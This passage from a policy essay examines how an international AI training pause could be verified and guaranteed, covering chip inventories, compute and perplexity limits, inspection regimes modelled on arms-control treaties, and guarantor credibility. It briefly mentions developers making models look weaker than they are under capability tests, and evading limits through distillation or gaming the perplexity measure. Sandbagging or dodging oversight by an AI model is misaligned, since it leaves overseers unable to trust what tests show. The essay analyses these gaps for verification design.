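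An inventory that starts today has to include chips sold years ago, and records of those chips have gaps. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on December 3 that he now believes computers containing Nvidia chips are being smuggled, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged smuggling to China. Huang called the supply chain "very complicated" because Nvidia sells chips to other companies that build them into computers. If Nvidia did not know where its chips had gone, an outside guarantor could hardly reconstruct their history from sales records.

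A buyer of smuggled chips also has a reason to leave them out of the inventory, even if it means to honour the pause, because declaring them could expose its suppliers. An agreement might have to promise amnesty for chips declared by a certain date. Washington would find that hard to accept, but without it the inventory would start out missing an unknown number of chips.

People may be the best source of evidence about hidden sites. If 200 people know about a secret training run, and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it during the year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. With only 30 people, it would be 26%. Baker and colleagues say more generally that the value of whistleblowers depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. If AI systems do more of the engineering, fewer people will need to know about a secret run.

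Intelligence agencies may also find a hidden site, but Baker and colleagues note that third parties have difficulty checking the agencies' evidence. This is a serious problem for a guarantor without agencies of its own. The leading power might show it an intercepted message and demand a penalty, without revealing enough about the source for the guarantor to judge whether the message was real. The treaty would need to specify whether such evidence justifies a penalty or only an inspection. Allowing only an inspection seems safer, provided that refusing it is itself a breach.

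### Why a limit on computing goes out of date

Compute is easier to check than most things an agreement might limit, but it is only a rough measure of what a model can do. Better algorithms let developers get more from the same number of operations. If algorithms became twice as efficient during the pause, a legal run of 10²⁷ operations in month twelve would produce a model that would have needed 2 × 10²⁷ at the start. The parties could halve the limit to compensate, but inspectors would then find violations harder to detect, because 16,000 missing chips would be enough for one instead of 32,000.

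Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that reasoning models, which spend more computing on each question, can gain capabilities without a new training run. Monitoring only training would miss these gains, so the agreement might also need to cover how much computing a party uses to run its models.

Distillation, in which developers train a model on the output of a stronger one, is another way to catch up without a very large run. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026) describes a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. The review found Chinese organisations using increasingly sophisticated methods to distil American models, and concluded that this could undercut American chip restrictions. The trailing power could do the same without exceeding the limit in the example agreement.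 The American companies that answer the queries would hold most of the evidence. To protect itself against distillation, the leading power has to negotiate a separate rule or restrict access to its models.

A guarantor can enforce a limit on operations perfectly and still fail to preserve the balance of power the parties had in mind when they signed. So it should promise only to uphold the technical rule, and the parties should agree on dates for reviewing that rule. Baker and colleagues similarly distinguish between checking that a model stayed below a limit and knowing whether the limit achieves the policy's purpose.

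### Algorithmic research

Limiting research would address the problem of efficiency directly. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would restrict dangerous AI research as well as the scale of training. Evidence of compliance would consist of code, experimental results, internal messages and what researchers know. None of this is visible from outside, and small experiments can look much like permitted work. So verification would require laboratories to give access to some of their most valuable secrets.

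Even a cooperative company may let an outside evaluator publish little of its evidence. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic gave METR extensive access but, to avoid helping other developers, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, although much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic had invited METR in. An inspector acting for China would presumably see less, and Chinese officials would have more reason to distrust a conclusion published without the evidence behind it.

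Some indirect measures may be easier to check. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing. The company also plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems. Computing allocation is probably the most useful of these for a treaty, because inspectors could compare it with chip records. An agreement might, for example, cap the chip time a laboratory spends on experiments. As AI takes over more of the research, more of that work will happen on chips that keep records. This would help inspectors, though they would still have to tell forbidden research from ordinary programming.

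For a short pause, leaving algorithms out of the penalty clause seems wiser. If inspectors cannot reliably tell whether a laboratory has discovered something, threatening to punish it for a discovery will deter little and may lead to false accusations.

### Model capabilities and the dispute over perplexity

The parties could instead limit what models are able to do. A verifier would give each new model agreed tests, perhaps of its skill at hacking or AI research. The developer would have to provide access to the model, and the verifier would have to confirm that it was the same model the developer was using. Scher and Thiergart suggest trusted execution environments, protected areas of a chip that run only code both sides have approved and keep the data hidden. Some Nvidia chips already have them, but they may not be secure against a determined state.

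Even with secure equipment, the verifier needs tests that measure the right things, and Scher and Thiergart say the science of testing is still in its early stages. A developer that wants to pass also has reason to make its model look weaker than it is. No one can test a model that its owner has not declared, so a limit on capabilities does not help with the problem of hidden sites.

A debate between OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026 concerned a simpler measure. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage they call pretraining. Perplexity measures how well it does so. If the model assigns probability pᵢ to each of the N pieces of text that actually come next, then

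log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

A perfect predictor scores 0, and worse predictors score higher. This score is the logarithm of perplexity, which researchers also call pretraining loss. Perplexity is e raised to this score. For example, a model that gives every correct piece a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 22, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. Developers would agree not to pass certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He published OpenAI's own figures as a first step.

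Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed those figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Log-perplexity on a fixed set of text from OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Faster progress makes a breach easier to distinguish from measurement error. An error of 0.02 used to equal about eleven months of progress, but at the new rate it equals about seven weeks. However, a cheat could also get far past the limit much sooner.

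Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good results, such as correct solutions to problems. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability scale, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Lorica also reports Anthropic's concern that limiting pretraining would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

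The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, still favours Pachocki's proposal to limit pre-training perplexity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, accept that companies could game the measure and that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for further training to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They also warn that companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them, so progress could be very fast once the limit ended. But they think that an imperfect standard would slow development and that companies could improve it over time. They want a third party to judge compliance, which the proposal does not specify.

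Checking perplexity requires much deeper access than checking compute, which is a bigger problem for a guarantor between rival states than among American companies. An outsider can see a data centre from space, but needs the pretrained model and a secret set of test text to measure perplexity. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors also to have to read the training algorithms and data to check for manipulation. Perplexity follows capability more closely than compute does, but because of the access it requires, it would make more sense as a second limit, once the parties had a trusted place to run the test, than as a replacement for counting chips.

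### AI inside weapons

Neither Washington nor Beijing could easily check whether the other was keeping to the Shenzhen understanding on human involvement in military decisions. A drone that waits for a person to approve its target may look exactly like one that does not, and its owner can change the software after an inspection. Verification would require access to the weapon, its code and its orders, which few armed forces would give a rival.

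Harack and colleagues attribute their low estimate to technical limits and political sensitivity. They expect detailed rules on weapons to remain hard to verify even after five years of work. An inquiry into a particular incident might be an exception. If weapons kept tamper-evident records of who approved each attack, a government could let investigators see the record of one disputed strike. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong argues that civilian AI systems could keep such records of their actions and prove them to outsiders without exposing the model. A military version would still depend on the owner agreeing to produce the record, and it would give no advance warning.

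Inspectors could in principle use the same methods in military data centres as in civilian ones, but governments will want to exempt the military ones. The example agreement could tolerate a small exemption, but the exempt and missing chips together would have to number fewer than 32,000, or a party could complete a forbidden training run without using any monitored chips. Limits on training could therefore cover some military AI before it is deployed. A promise about how weapons behave in the field would still rest mostly on trust, so a guarantor should be reluctant to attach automatic penalties to it.

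### Why better monitoring can make a deal harder

In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered to accept three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites, where they might also spy. The two governments failed to agree, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests. Daley, a Canadian professor and AI officer, uses this episode to argue that better instruments alone will not make an AI agreement possible.

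Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman identified a trade-off when they asked why arms control is so rare. A state needs to see enough to know that its rival is complying, but the same access may reveal weaknesses in the rival that the state could exploit in a later crisis or war. An agreement is possible only if some level of access is enough for the side watching and tolerable for the side being watched. The trade-off is worst when a facility does both permitted and forbidden work and observing it from outside is not enough.

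Missile silos are fairly easy to verify because they are fixed, visible and have one purpose. Biological laboratories are much harder, since the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons. Daley places AI data centres between the two. They are large and use a lot of power, but one site may serve commercial customers, researchers and intelligence agencies. An inspector checking the size of a training run could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its chips and how its best laboratory works.

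Under the compliance condition, better monitoring can destroy a deal by exposing too many secrets. In the earlier invented example, complying is worth 10, having no deal is worth 0 and the required chance of detection is 0.60. If limited access gives only a 0.55 chance, that is too low. Closer access raises it to 0.70 but exposes secrets worth 8, so complying is now worth 2. The required chance rises to 0.65, which the closer access still meets, so the deal holds. Then analysts find a way to get more from the same data. Detection rises to 0.80, but the rival can now work out secrets worth 12 in total. Complying is worth −2, so the party would rather have no deal.

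Daley expects AI to make this problem worse because it is so useful for analysis. A series of harmless-looking reports, combined with satellite images and job advertisements, might reveal when a laboratory plans to finish its next model. Governments also have to consider what future systems could learn from data they hand over today. They will therefore restrict access, which leaves their rivals uncertain. Domestic opponents can point to that uncertainty and demand stricter checks, and those demands increase the fear of spying.

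Methods that re-run work without revealing it are meant to escape this cycle, and Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about them than Daley is. Daley agrees that cryptography can limit what a single message reveals. But he calls it a conjecture that a whole monitoring system could do so against a hostile state, and a government would still have to decide how much remaining risk to accept. His argument is qualitative, so it does not show how strong the cycle would be. The cycle is most worrying when a government is looking for reasons to refuse. A government that mainly wants reassurance may settle for imperfect evidence, as a party in a trust dilemma could.

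Daley's main remedy is "filterability", meaning that the monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected party check what information left the site. A promise by inspectors to ignore the secrets they see would not meet this standard. He also wants specialists from both sides to test the equipment together before negotiators take fixed positions, measuring what it detects, what it leaks and how quickly it gives a warning. An international group of scientists spent two decades on similar work for the nuclear test ban, so Daley proposes short rounds of testing for AI, which could begin as parallel national exercises or unofficial ones.

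## Choosing who inspects

Once specialists from both sides have agreed on the instruments, the rivals have to decide who will use them in the data centres. They can inspect each other, create a new body, or give the work to an existing one. Mutual inspection is the fastest to set up, and each government can trust its own inspectors. An outside body starts later and knows less, but a guarantor can act on its findings without taking one rival's word against the other's.

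### What earlier treaties chose

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, June 2026) compares 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. It uses a database of arms control agreements kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre, a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden. Bilateral treaties relied on the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time and on an institution's inspectors 4.9% of the time. Multilateral treaties relied on an institution's inspectors 47.4% of the time. If each mechanism counts once, these percentages imply that 3 of 61 bilateral mechanisms and 18 of 38 multilateral ones used an institution's inspectors.

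The pattern is clear, but the cases are not independent, because the treaties average three mechanisms each and negotiators copy earlier treaties. For example, the American ambassador Steven Steiner said in International Information Programs' *U.S. Envoy Welcomes Conclusion of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001) that the inspection rules for long-range missiles drew heavily on those for intermediate-range ones.

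The counts also show what negotiators chose, not how well it worked. Two governments need only two teams to inspect each other, whereas ten would need 90 pairings of inspector and host, so convenience alone could explain most of the difference in the counts. The counts also leave out rivals who wanted a neutral inspector but could not agree on one.

In the database, all ten promises not to interfere with the other side's satellites and other national technical means appear in bilateral treaties, as do all seven bans on concealment. The drafters of a multilateral AI treaty with a neutral inspectorate would need to add these provisions deliberately, because the multilateral treaties in the database offer no model for them.

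### American inspectors at a Soviet missile plant

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had made one banned missile, the SS-20, and went on assembling a permitted one, the SS-25, which had a similar first stage and left the plant in a similar canister and railcar. *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a history of the American inspections on the Federation of American Scientists' website, gives one measurable difference: the second stage was 2.87 metres long on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25.

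The treaty let the United States keep up to 30 inspectors at the plant's gates, day and night. They could patrol the perimeter and weigh, measure and scan railcars big enough to hold a banned missile, but they could not enter the plant. They could also have a canister opened eight times a year. If 80 canisters left in a year and ten held banned missiles (both figures are invented), opening eight at random would reveal at least one of the ten 67% of the time, even without the scanner.

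Soviet inspectors had similar rights at a rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah, which the United States had offered for reciprocity. According to FAS, Soviet officials at Votkinsk often asked the Americans how the inspectors in Utah were doing. Each government could retaliate if the other mistreated its inspectors, which a neutral inspectorate cannot do.

The arrangement survived one serious dispute. On March 1, 1990, Soviet officials, who had not yet accepted the X-ray scanner as ready for use, refused to let the Americans scan a railcar holding a missile. The Americans watched the railcar until March 9, when the Soviets moved it out and sent two more missiles past the scanner. The US Secretary of State protested, experts from both governments spent five days at the plant, and the scanner was in use by the end of the month. According to FAS, the two governments settled the matter without an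 arbitrator. A similar delay would do more harm in the example agreement, where 100,000 chips could complete about a quarter of a forbidden run in a month.

Mutual inspection began quickly after the treaty took effect on June 1, 1988, and 24 Americans were at Votkinsk by July 2. The US inspection agency started with 40 people and carried out more than 230 inspections in its first year, according to *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, an encyclopedia entry. Over thirteen years, the United States made 540 inspections, and the Soviet Union and its successor states made 311. The totals did not have to match, because the Soviet side had far more sites to inspect.

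The INF ban had no end date, but inspection rights lasted thirteen years, and the weakness of this arrangement appeared after the inspectors left. *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a fact sheet from the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, confirms the ceiling of 30 inspectors and dates the end of INF monitoring at both plants to May 31, 2001. NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* reports that Washington raised concerns about Russian violations from at least 2013. Reuters' *Russia Says it Won't Let U.S. Inspect Missile* (2018) reports that Moscow refused to allow an inspection of the disputed missile but insisted that its range was legal. The United States left the treaty in 2019. An AI agreement should therefore keep its inspectors in place for as long as any limit applies, including during a staged restart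 after the pause.

### The chemical weapons inspectorate

An AI treaty might create a new body to carry out inspections, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The OPCW has implemented the convention since 1997 and has about 100 inspectors. Member states declare their relevant chemicals and sites, and the inspectors check the declarations. Many of the sites belong to private companies, as most large AI data centres do.

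Money limits how much the inspectors can check. India noted in a 2025 statement to the other member states, *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027*, that the OPCW planned only 210 industry inspections for 2026, compared with 241 per year before the pandemic.

Politics limits which accusations the inspectors can pursue. In October 2025 the OPCW's Director-General (2025) reminded member states that his staff can investigate alleged chemical weapons use only if a state asks them to. The convention also lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member state, and the OPCW (2025) trains staff for such a request. But states have been reluctant to accuse each other, especially, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues note, when a great power backs the suspected violator. In an AI pause, one of the suspects would itself be a great power.

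They propose automatic triggers to get around this. If a declared data centre's power use did not match its reported work, inspectors would visit without any government having to make an accusation. This is a good idea for known sites, but a hidden site provides no readings to set off a trigger.

Syria shows how long an undeclared site can escape a neutral inspectorate. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, but OPCW staff learned of one location with undeclared items only in August 2025, when chemical weapons experts from the fallen Assad government told them about it. The staff advised the new authorities to secure the items, some of which might count as chemical weapons, but had to postpone a visit because the area was unsafe. They went only after Syria sent the necessary information in January 2026, according to the OPCW (2026). The lead came from former insiders, which supports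 the case for protecting whistleblowers in an AI agreement.

### Argentina and Brazil's joint agency

Argentina and Brazil combined mutual inspection with inspection by an existing international body. In July 1991 they founded ABACC, a joint agency that checks that neither country diverts nuclear material to weapons. That December the two countries, ABACC and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) signed a four-party agreement. *The NSG decision on sensitive nuclear transfers* (Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich, 2012) describes how the agreement provides for joint inspections by the two agencies.

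ABACC is small, with a budget that Dunlap (2022), in *ABACC to the future*, puts at about $5 million a year, split equally between Argentina and Brazil. Its officials come in pairs, one from each country. Engineers from each country inspect the other's facilities and work in their own nuclear industry between missions, so they know in detail the kind of plant they are visiting, which IAEA inspectors may not. The agency has no laboratory of its own, so a sample from Brazil may go to Argentina for analysis. ABACC reports that in 2025 it had 98 inspectors, carried out 119 inspections and had 75 facilities under its safeguards.

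Engineers from each country provide the expertise to inspect the other, while the IAEA assures everyone else that the two are not covering for each other. A guarantor of an AI pause might need similar assurance if it feared that Washington and Beijing would quietly agree to overlook violations, for example to avoid a penalty that would embarrass both.

Two former directors of ABACC told Dunlap that it had needed compatible technical systems, political and military confidence, and two countries willing to accept strict inspection. Engineers built the confidence first, in working groups that met every month from the mid-1980s, and politicians followed. Neither Brazil nor Argentina had nuclear weapons. Dunlap thinks the model is unlikely to work where only one rival has them, but might work between two nuclear powers such as India and Pakistan. By analogy, the size of one rival's lead in AI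 matters, and a six-month lead may be small enough for the model to work. The years of preparation are harder to reproduce, because the US-China talks on AI have barely begun.

### Inspectors inside AI companies

The most ambitious version of mutual inspection is Whole-Lab Inspection, in which the United States and China would each place inspectors inside the other's leading AI companies. Choussat and Khoja (2026), two researchers at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, propose it in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*. The inspectors would have broad physical access to offices and data centres, and could question employees about their work. They could also read, but not change, internal messages, work logs, code and records of computing use. They would see roughly what a company's head of information security can see, but would have no power to intervene.

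Choussat and Khoja think inspections could start now because companies already collect most of the evidence. They say most AI companies record employees' screens and keystrokes and log experiments, so an inspector would mainly need permission to read these records. AI agents could search the records and pass suspicious passages to people. Inspectors could then enforce rules that can't be enforced by counting chips, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research by themselves.

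Cold War inspections are a weaker precedent for AI inspections than Choussat and Khoja suggest. They point out that Russian and American inspectors entered each other's bases and counted warheads. But counting warheads teaches an inspector little about how to build them, and at Votkinsk the Americans could not even go inside the factory. An inspector has to understand forbidden AI research to recognise it, and will take that understanding home even if their access is read-only.

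One response to the fear that inspectors will expose secrets is that the secrets are leaking anyway. Employees change companies, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on internal message boards, and a determined state can bribe insiders or break into networks. If so, inspection adds little to the loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a party's secrets are worth 20 to it and spies would get 80% of them regardless. Inspection then exposes only the remaining secrets, worth 4, which lowers the value of complying from 10 to 6. The chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises only from 0.60 to 0.63. But if spies would get just half the secrets, inspection exposes secrets worth 10, and the party gains nothing from the deal.

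Washington is likely to value its AI secrets more than Beijing values its own, because the leading country has more to give away. In April 2026, Mahmood testified to a House committee that China's best AI was about seven months behind America's and accused Chinese companies of stealing American technology with state backing. A government that believes this will find it strange to respond by letting Chinese inspectors read American code. If it accepts the argument that theft is easy, it may spend more on security instead.

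A commenter on the LessWrong version of *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* objected that inspectors would not see classified sites, that security agencies would resist giving up an advantage, and that research is hard to separate from the ordinary running of models. The reply was that chip tracking would expose any large hidden project, and that a refusal to open a known site would justify coercion, including sabotage. Chip tracking is a reasonable answer if the inventory is good. The threat of sabotage is less reassuring, because a government may have honest military reasons to keep a site closed, and attacking it could start the conflict that the pause was meant to avoid.

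Local law can also be an obstacle. GMP Compliance's *Chinese Anti-Espionage Law causes quite a Stir* explains that China's widened anti-espionage law could in theory cover audits and inspections, and that the authorities can stop foreign suspects from leaving the country. According to Pharmaceutical Technology, a German industry association said that many German medicines inspectors were refusing to visit, although no Western inspector had been arrested. Reading an AI laboratory's code is much more sensitive work than checking a pill factory, so a treaty would have to give inspectors immunity and a guaranteed right to leave.

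The example agreement does not need such deep access, because inspectors can check the size of training runs without reading researchers' messages. Scher and Thiergart suggest building AI data centres apart from other data centres and from military sites, which would reduce what an inspector learns by accident. Whole-Lab Inspection becomes more attractive if the parties also want to limit research.

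### Finding people who can do the work

Any organisation that employs the inspectors will struggle to recruit them, because AI engineering pays much more. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. OPCW's *Director, Verification (D-2) (Re-opened)* lists a salary of about $15,952 a month, or $191,000 a year, for one of the organisation's most senior posts.

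For the governments, the pay scales are a bigger problem than the total cost. If eight companies each needed 30 inspectors, as many as the INF Treaty allowed at Votkinsk, salaries for the 240 people would come to $31 million a year at $130,000 each and $120 million at $500,000 each. If one advanced chip costs $30,000 (another invented figure), a data centre with 100,000 of them costs $3 billion in chips alone. The parties could easily afford the higher salaries, but an international body would have to persuade its members to pay an AI inspector several times as much as its own director.

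Experienced inspectors are also hard to keep. A job advertisement from the OPCW describes it as a "non-career organisation" where professional staff may serve no more than seven years. This prevents a permanent bureaucracy, but it means every inspector will need another job within seven years. An AI inspector's obvious next employer is one of the inspected companies or one of their rivals. Inspectors might have to accept a compensated waiting period before joining such a company, which would raise the cost further.

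Borrowing engineers from industry, as ABACC does, would solve the skills problem but make the secrecy problem worse. An engineer from a Brazilian reactor gains little commercial advantage from visiting an Argentine one, while an engineer on loan from one AI company would learn things at another that their employer wants to know. University researchers and retired engineers are safer choices, but AI changes so fast that their knowledge may soon be out of date. The inspection procedures will also go out of date. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the chemical weapons rules of 1997 still largely work, whereas AI capabilities change on cycles of six to 24 months.

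For mutual inspection, each side needs competent people to receive the other's inspectors and resolve disagreements about what they find. Asia Society found a gap between expertise and authority in both governments, which would make this harder.

### What a neutral inspector adds and lacks

A neutral inspector's findings are harder to dismiss as partisan. Suppose, using invented rates throughout, that a guarantor initially sees a 10% chance that the trailing power has broken the agreement. Inspectors from the leading power would report a real breach 95% of the time, but would also allege a breach 20% of the time when there was none, because they expect to gain from the penalty. If they report a breach, the chance that it is real is 0.095/(0.095 + 0.18), or 35%, which is too low for any sensible guarantor to seize assets. If neutral inspectors detect breaches just as well but raise false alarms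 only 2% of the time, the chance that a breach they report is real rises to 84%.

A neutral inspector can also keep a party's secrets from its rival. The inspected company shows its records to the neutral staff, who tell the rival only whether the company complied. This works only if the staff don't leak what they see. The treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require them to keep it confidential and make leaks a crime. Companies may still doubt that their secrets are safe. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the American drug industry lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets.

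A neutral inspector's main weakness is that it has little ability to gather intelligence. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains that IAEA inspectors looking for secret facilities rely on voluntary tips from national agencies, which have spies and satellites. The IAEA demanded a special inspection in North Korea after states supplied it with intelligence, but North Korea refused. An AI inspectorate would get its best leads from Washington and Beijing, and each would pass on evidence against the other while withholding evidence about itself.

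Baker's review of the record favours neither mutual inspection nor inspection by a third party. The strongest mutual systems between Washington and Moscow and the strongest IAEA system have had no known major failures. The failures occurred under an earlier IAEA system that focused on declared nuclear facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections. Inspectors' power to look beyond declared sites seems to matter more than their nationality.

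Using an existing body would save some time, since it already has offices, legal immunities and a budget. The IAEA is the usual candidate, but it already carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, and its inspectors are experts in uranium and plutonium. Andersson Sundén and colleagues advise against adding AI to its duties. The IAEA also took years to become an effective inspector. Its standard inspection agreement dates from the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding. A twelve-month pause would end long before a new body reached that stage.

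### When the rivals can do without an outsider

Mutual inspection is enough when only the governments that sent the inspectors have to believe them. In the example agreement, suppose the leading power's only remedy for cheating is to restart its own training. If its inspectors report a hidden run, it can act on their word, and a third party would only add delay. Mutual inspection is also enough in a trust dilemma, provided each government can see for itself that the other is holding back.

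Several other conditions have to hold for rivals to inspect each other. The agreement must have only two parties, or very few. Each side must be willing to let the other's experts near its secrets, which is easier if the two are close in ability or the rules require only shallow access. Both need enough qualified people. Their relations must also be steady enough for inspections to continue during a dispute over something else, such as Taiwan or chip exports. If one of these conditions isn't met, the rivals might still be able to inspect each other under narrower rules, such as switching off chips instead of checking what they compute.

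An outside inspector is needed when someone other than the two rivals has to act. A guarantor that has promised to penalise a breach cannot rely on the accuser's inspectors, no matter who has the authority to declare a breach. Third countries that accepted limits in return for the pause may also want independent proof. If the leading power will not admit Chinese inspectors on any terms, neutral inspectors may be the only ones it lets in.

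The parties can use more than one kind of inspector. The draft treaty from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues has an international technical body and separate American and Chinese verification efforts, which build on each country's intelligence agencies and receive the body's data. For a twelve-month pause, the rivals' own inspectors could start within weeks, as they did under the INF Treaty, while a few neutral observers accompany them and receive the same readings. If the two teams disagreed about a data centre, the observers could give the guarantor a third account of what was there. They would not need to find hidden sites or match the rivals' expertise to do this.

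## Choosing a guarantor with the means and the will to act

An accurate report of a breach does the violator no harm unless somebody acts on it. Walter found that civil-war settlements with an outside guarantee nearly always held, and set three conditions for believing that the guarantor will act. The guarantor must have its own interest in keeping the promise, such as investments, an alliance or old colonial ties. It must be willing to use force and strong enough to punish whichever side breaks the treaty. It must also be able to show its resolve before anyone tests it.

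Walter's guarantors met the second condition by being much bigger than the parties. Syria could occupy Lebanon, and Ethiopia dwarfed Sudan. To meet the third, Syria kept enough troops in Lebanon that it would not need reinforcements. Britain's force in Zimbabwe was small but served as a trip wire, because an attack on the assembly points would also have been an attack on British soldiers. Walter adds that a guarantor can get its own government's approval in advance.

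No outsider is far more powerful than the United States or China. A guarantor of an AI pause would therefore have to punish violations by withholding something both countries want, and it would show resolve by passing the necessary laws before the pause began. Patell and Guest call this kind of signal "tying hands" because the government suffers later if it breaks its word. They doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary. Voters in a middle power might be even more forgiving, and thank their government for staying out of a quarrel between two stronger countries.

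### What a doubtful guarantor is worth

The compliance condition can include this doubt. Let q now stand for the chance that the guarantor imposes the penalty once inspectors have caught a cheat. The expected loss falls from L to qL, and complying pays if

p ≥ (g − c)/(g + qL)

With g = 100, c = 10 and L = 50, the required chance of detection is 0.60 if the guarantor is certain to act. It rises to 90/125, or 0.72, if q is 0.5.

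This version assumes that being caught spoils the gain even if the guarantor does nothing, because the other side restarts its own training in time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) makes that assumption the test of any pause, arguing that an agreement holds only while each country can still answer a secret advance. If it can't, a cheat that is caught but not punished keeps the whole gain. Cheating is then worth g − pq(g + L), and complying pays only if

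pq ≥ (g − c)/(g + L)

| Chance that the guarantor acts (q) | Required detection if exposure spoils the gain | Required detection if only the guarantor can spoil it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | Impossible |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | Impossible |
| 0 | 0.90 | Impossible |

In the right-hand column, no amount of inspection can make up for a guarantor that is less than 60% likely to act. A hesitant guarantor is therefore useless to parties that can't protect themselves, who need a guarantor most, though parties that can protect themselves can tolerate one.

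The guarantor's likelihood of punishing a violation, q, can also differ between the parties. An ally of the leading power might be 90% likely to punish the trailing power and 10% likely to punish the leader. Even in the easier case, inspectors would need a 0.62 chance of catching the trailing power and a 0.86 chance of catching the leader. Kydd studied a separate problem, whether a biased outsider's information is believable.

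A government deciding whether to act will weigh the benefits against the retaliation it expects. Suppose a guarantor values the pause at 40 units and thinks its penalty has a one-in-four chance of saving it, so acting is worth 10. Keeping its word is worth another 5. If it expects retaliation to do 20 units of harm, it will stay out. A law that imposes the penalty automatically would change the decision if repealing it would do ministers 15 units of political damage, because the reasons to act would then total 30. But the party facing the penalty chooses how hard to retaliate, and a great power can threaten to raise the harm from 20 to 50.

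### Locarno, where both guarantors stayed out

Britain and Italy were tested as guarantors in 1936. Under the Locarno treaty of 1925, they had joined Germany, France and Belgium in guaranteeing, "collectively and severally", Germany's borders with France and Belgium. The treaty also guaranteed the demilitarisation of the Rhineland, the German territory along those borders where the Versailles treaty barred Germany from keeping troops or fortifications.

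Under Article 4, a country that alleged a breach would normally take it to the Council of the League of Nations. If the Council confirmed the breach, each of the other signatories would come immediately to the victim's assistance. If the breach was flagrant, they would help without waiting for the Council, but each would first have to satisfy itself that the breach was an unprovoked act of aggression and that fighting, a border crossing or the massing of troops in the zone made immediate action necessary.

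German troops marched into the Rhineland on March 7, 1936. The breach was easy to detect, and the Council confirmed it twelve days later. Britain and Italy took no military action, and Germany kept the Rhineland.

Judged by Walter's conditions, the guarantee had already weakened. Italy's interest had changed because Britain and France had joined League sanctions against it for invading Ethiopia. Many people in Britain thought Germany was only reoccupying its own territory, and the British army was not fit to fight on the continent. The last Allied occupation troops had left the Rhineland in 1930, so there was no longer a trip wire. Britain's impartiality also made its promise harder to carry out. Britain had guaranteed France and Germany against each other, so it could hardly plan a joint campaign with one general staff without offering the same to the other.

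The guarantors were not solely to blame, because France, the party with the most to lose, did not march either. When the victim hesitates, a guarantor can use that to excuse its own inaction.

The first procedure in Article 4 looks close to automatic, but the second, which was supposed to be faster, let each guarantor decide for itself whether the breach was serious enough. An AI treaty with a similar clause would let a guarantor agree that 150,000 chips had run a forbidden training job and then conclude that the job was not an act of aggression. It would be better to have an arbitrator rule on the breach and to require the guarantor to act on that ruling without making a second judgment.

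### Budapest, where a signatory became the violator

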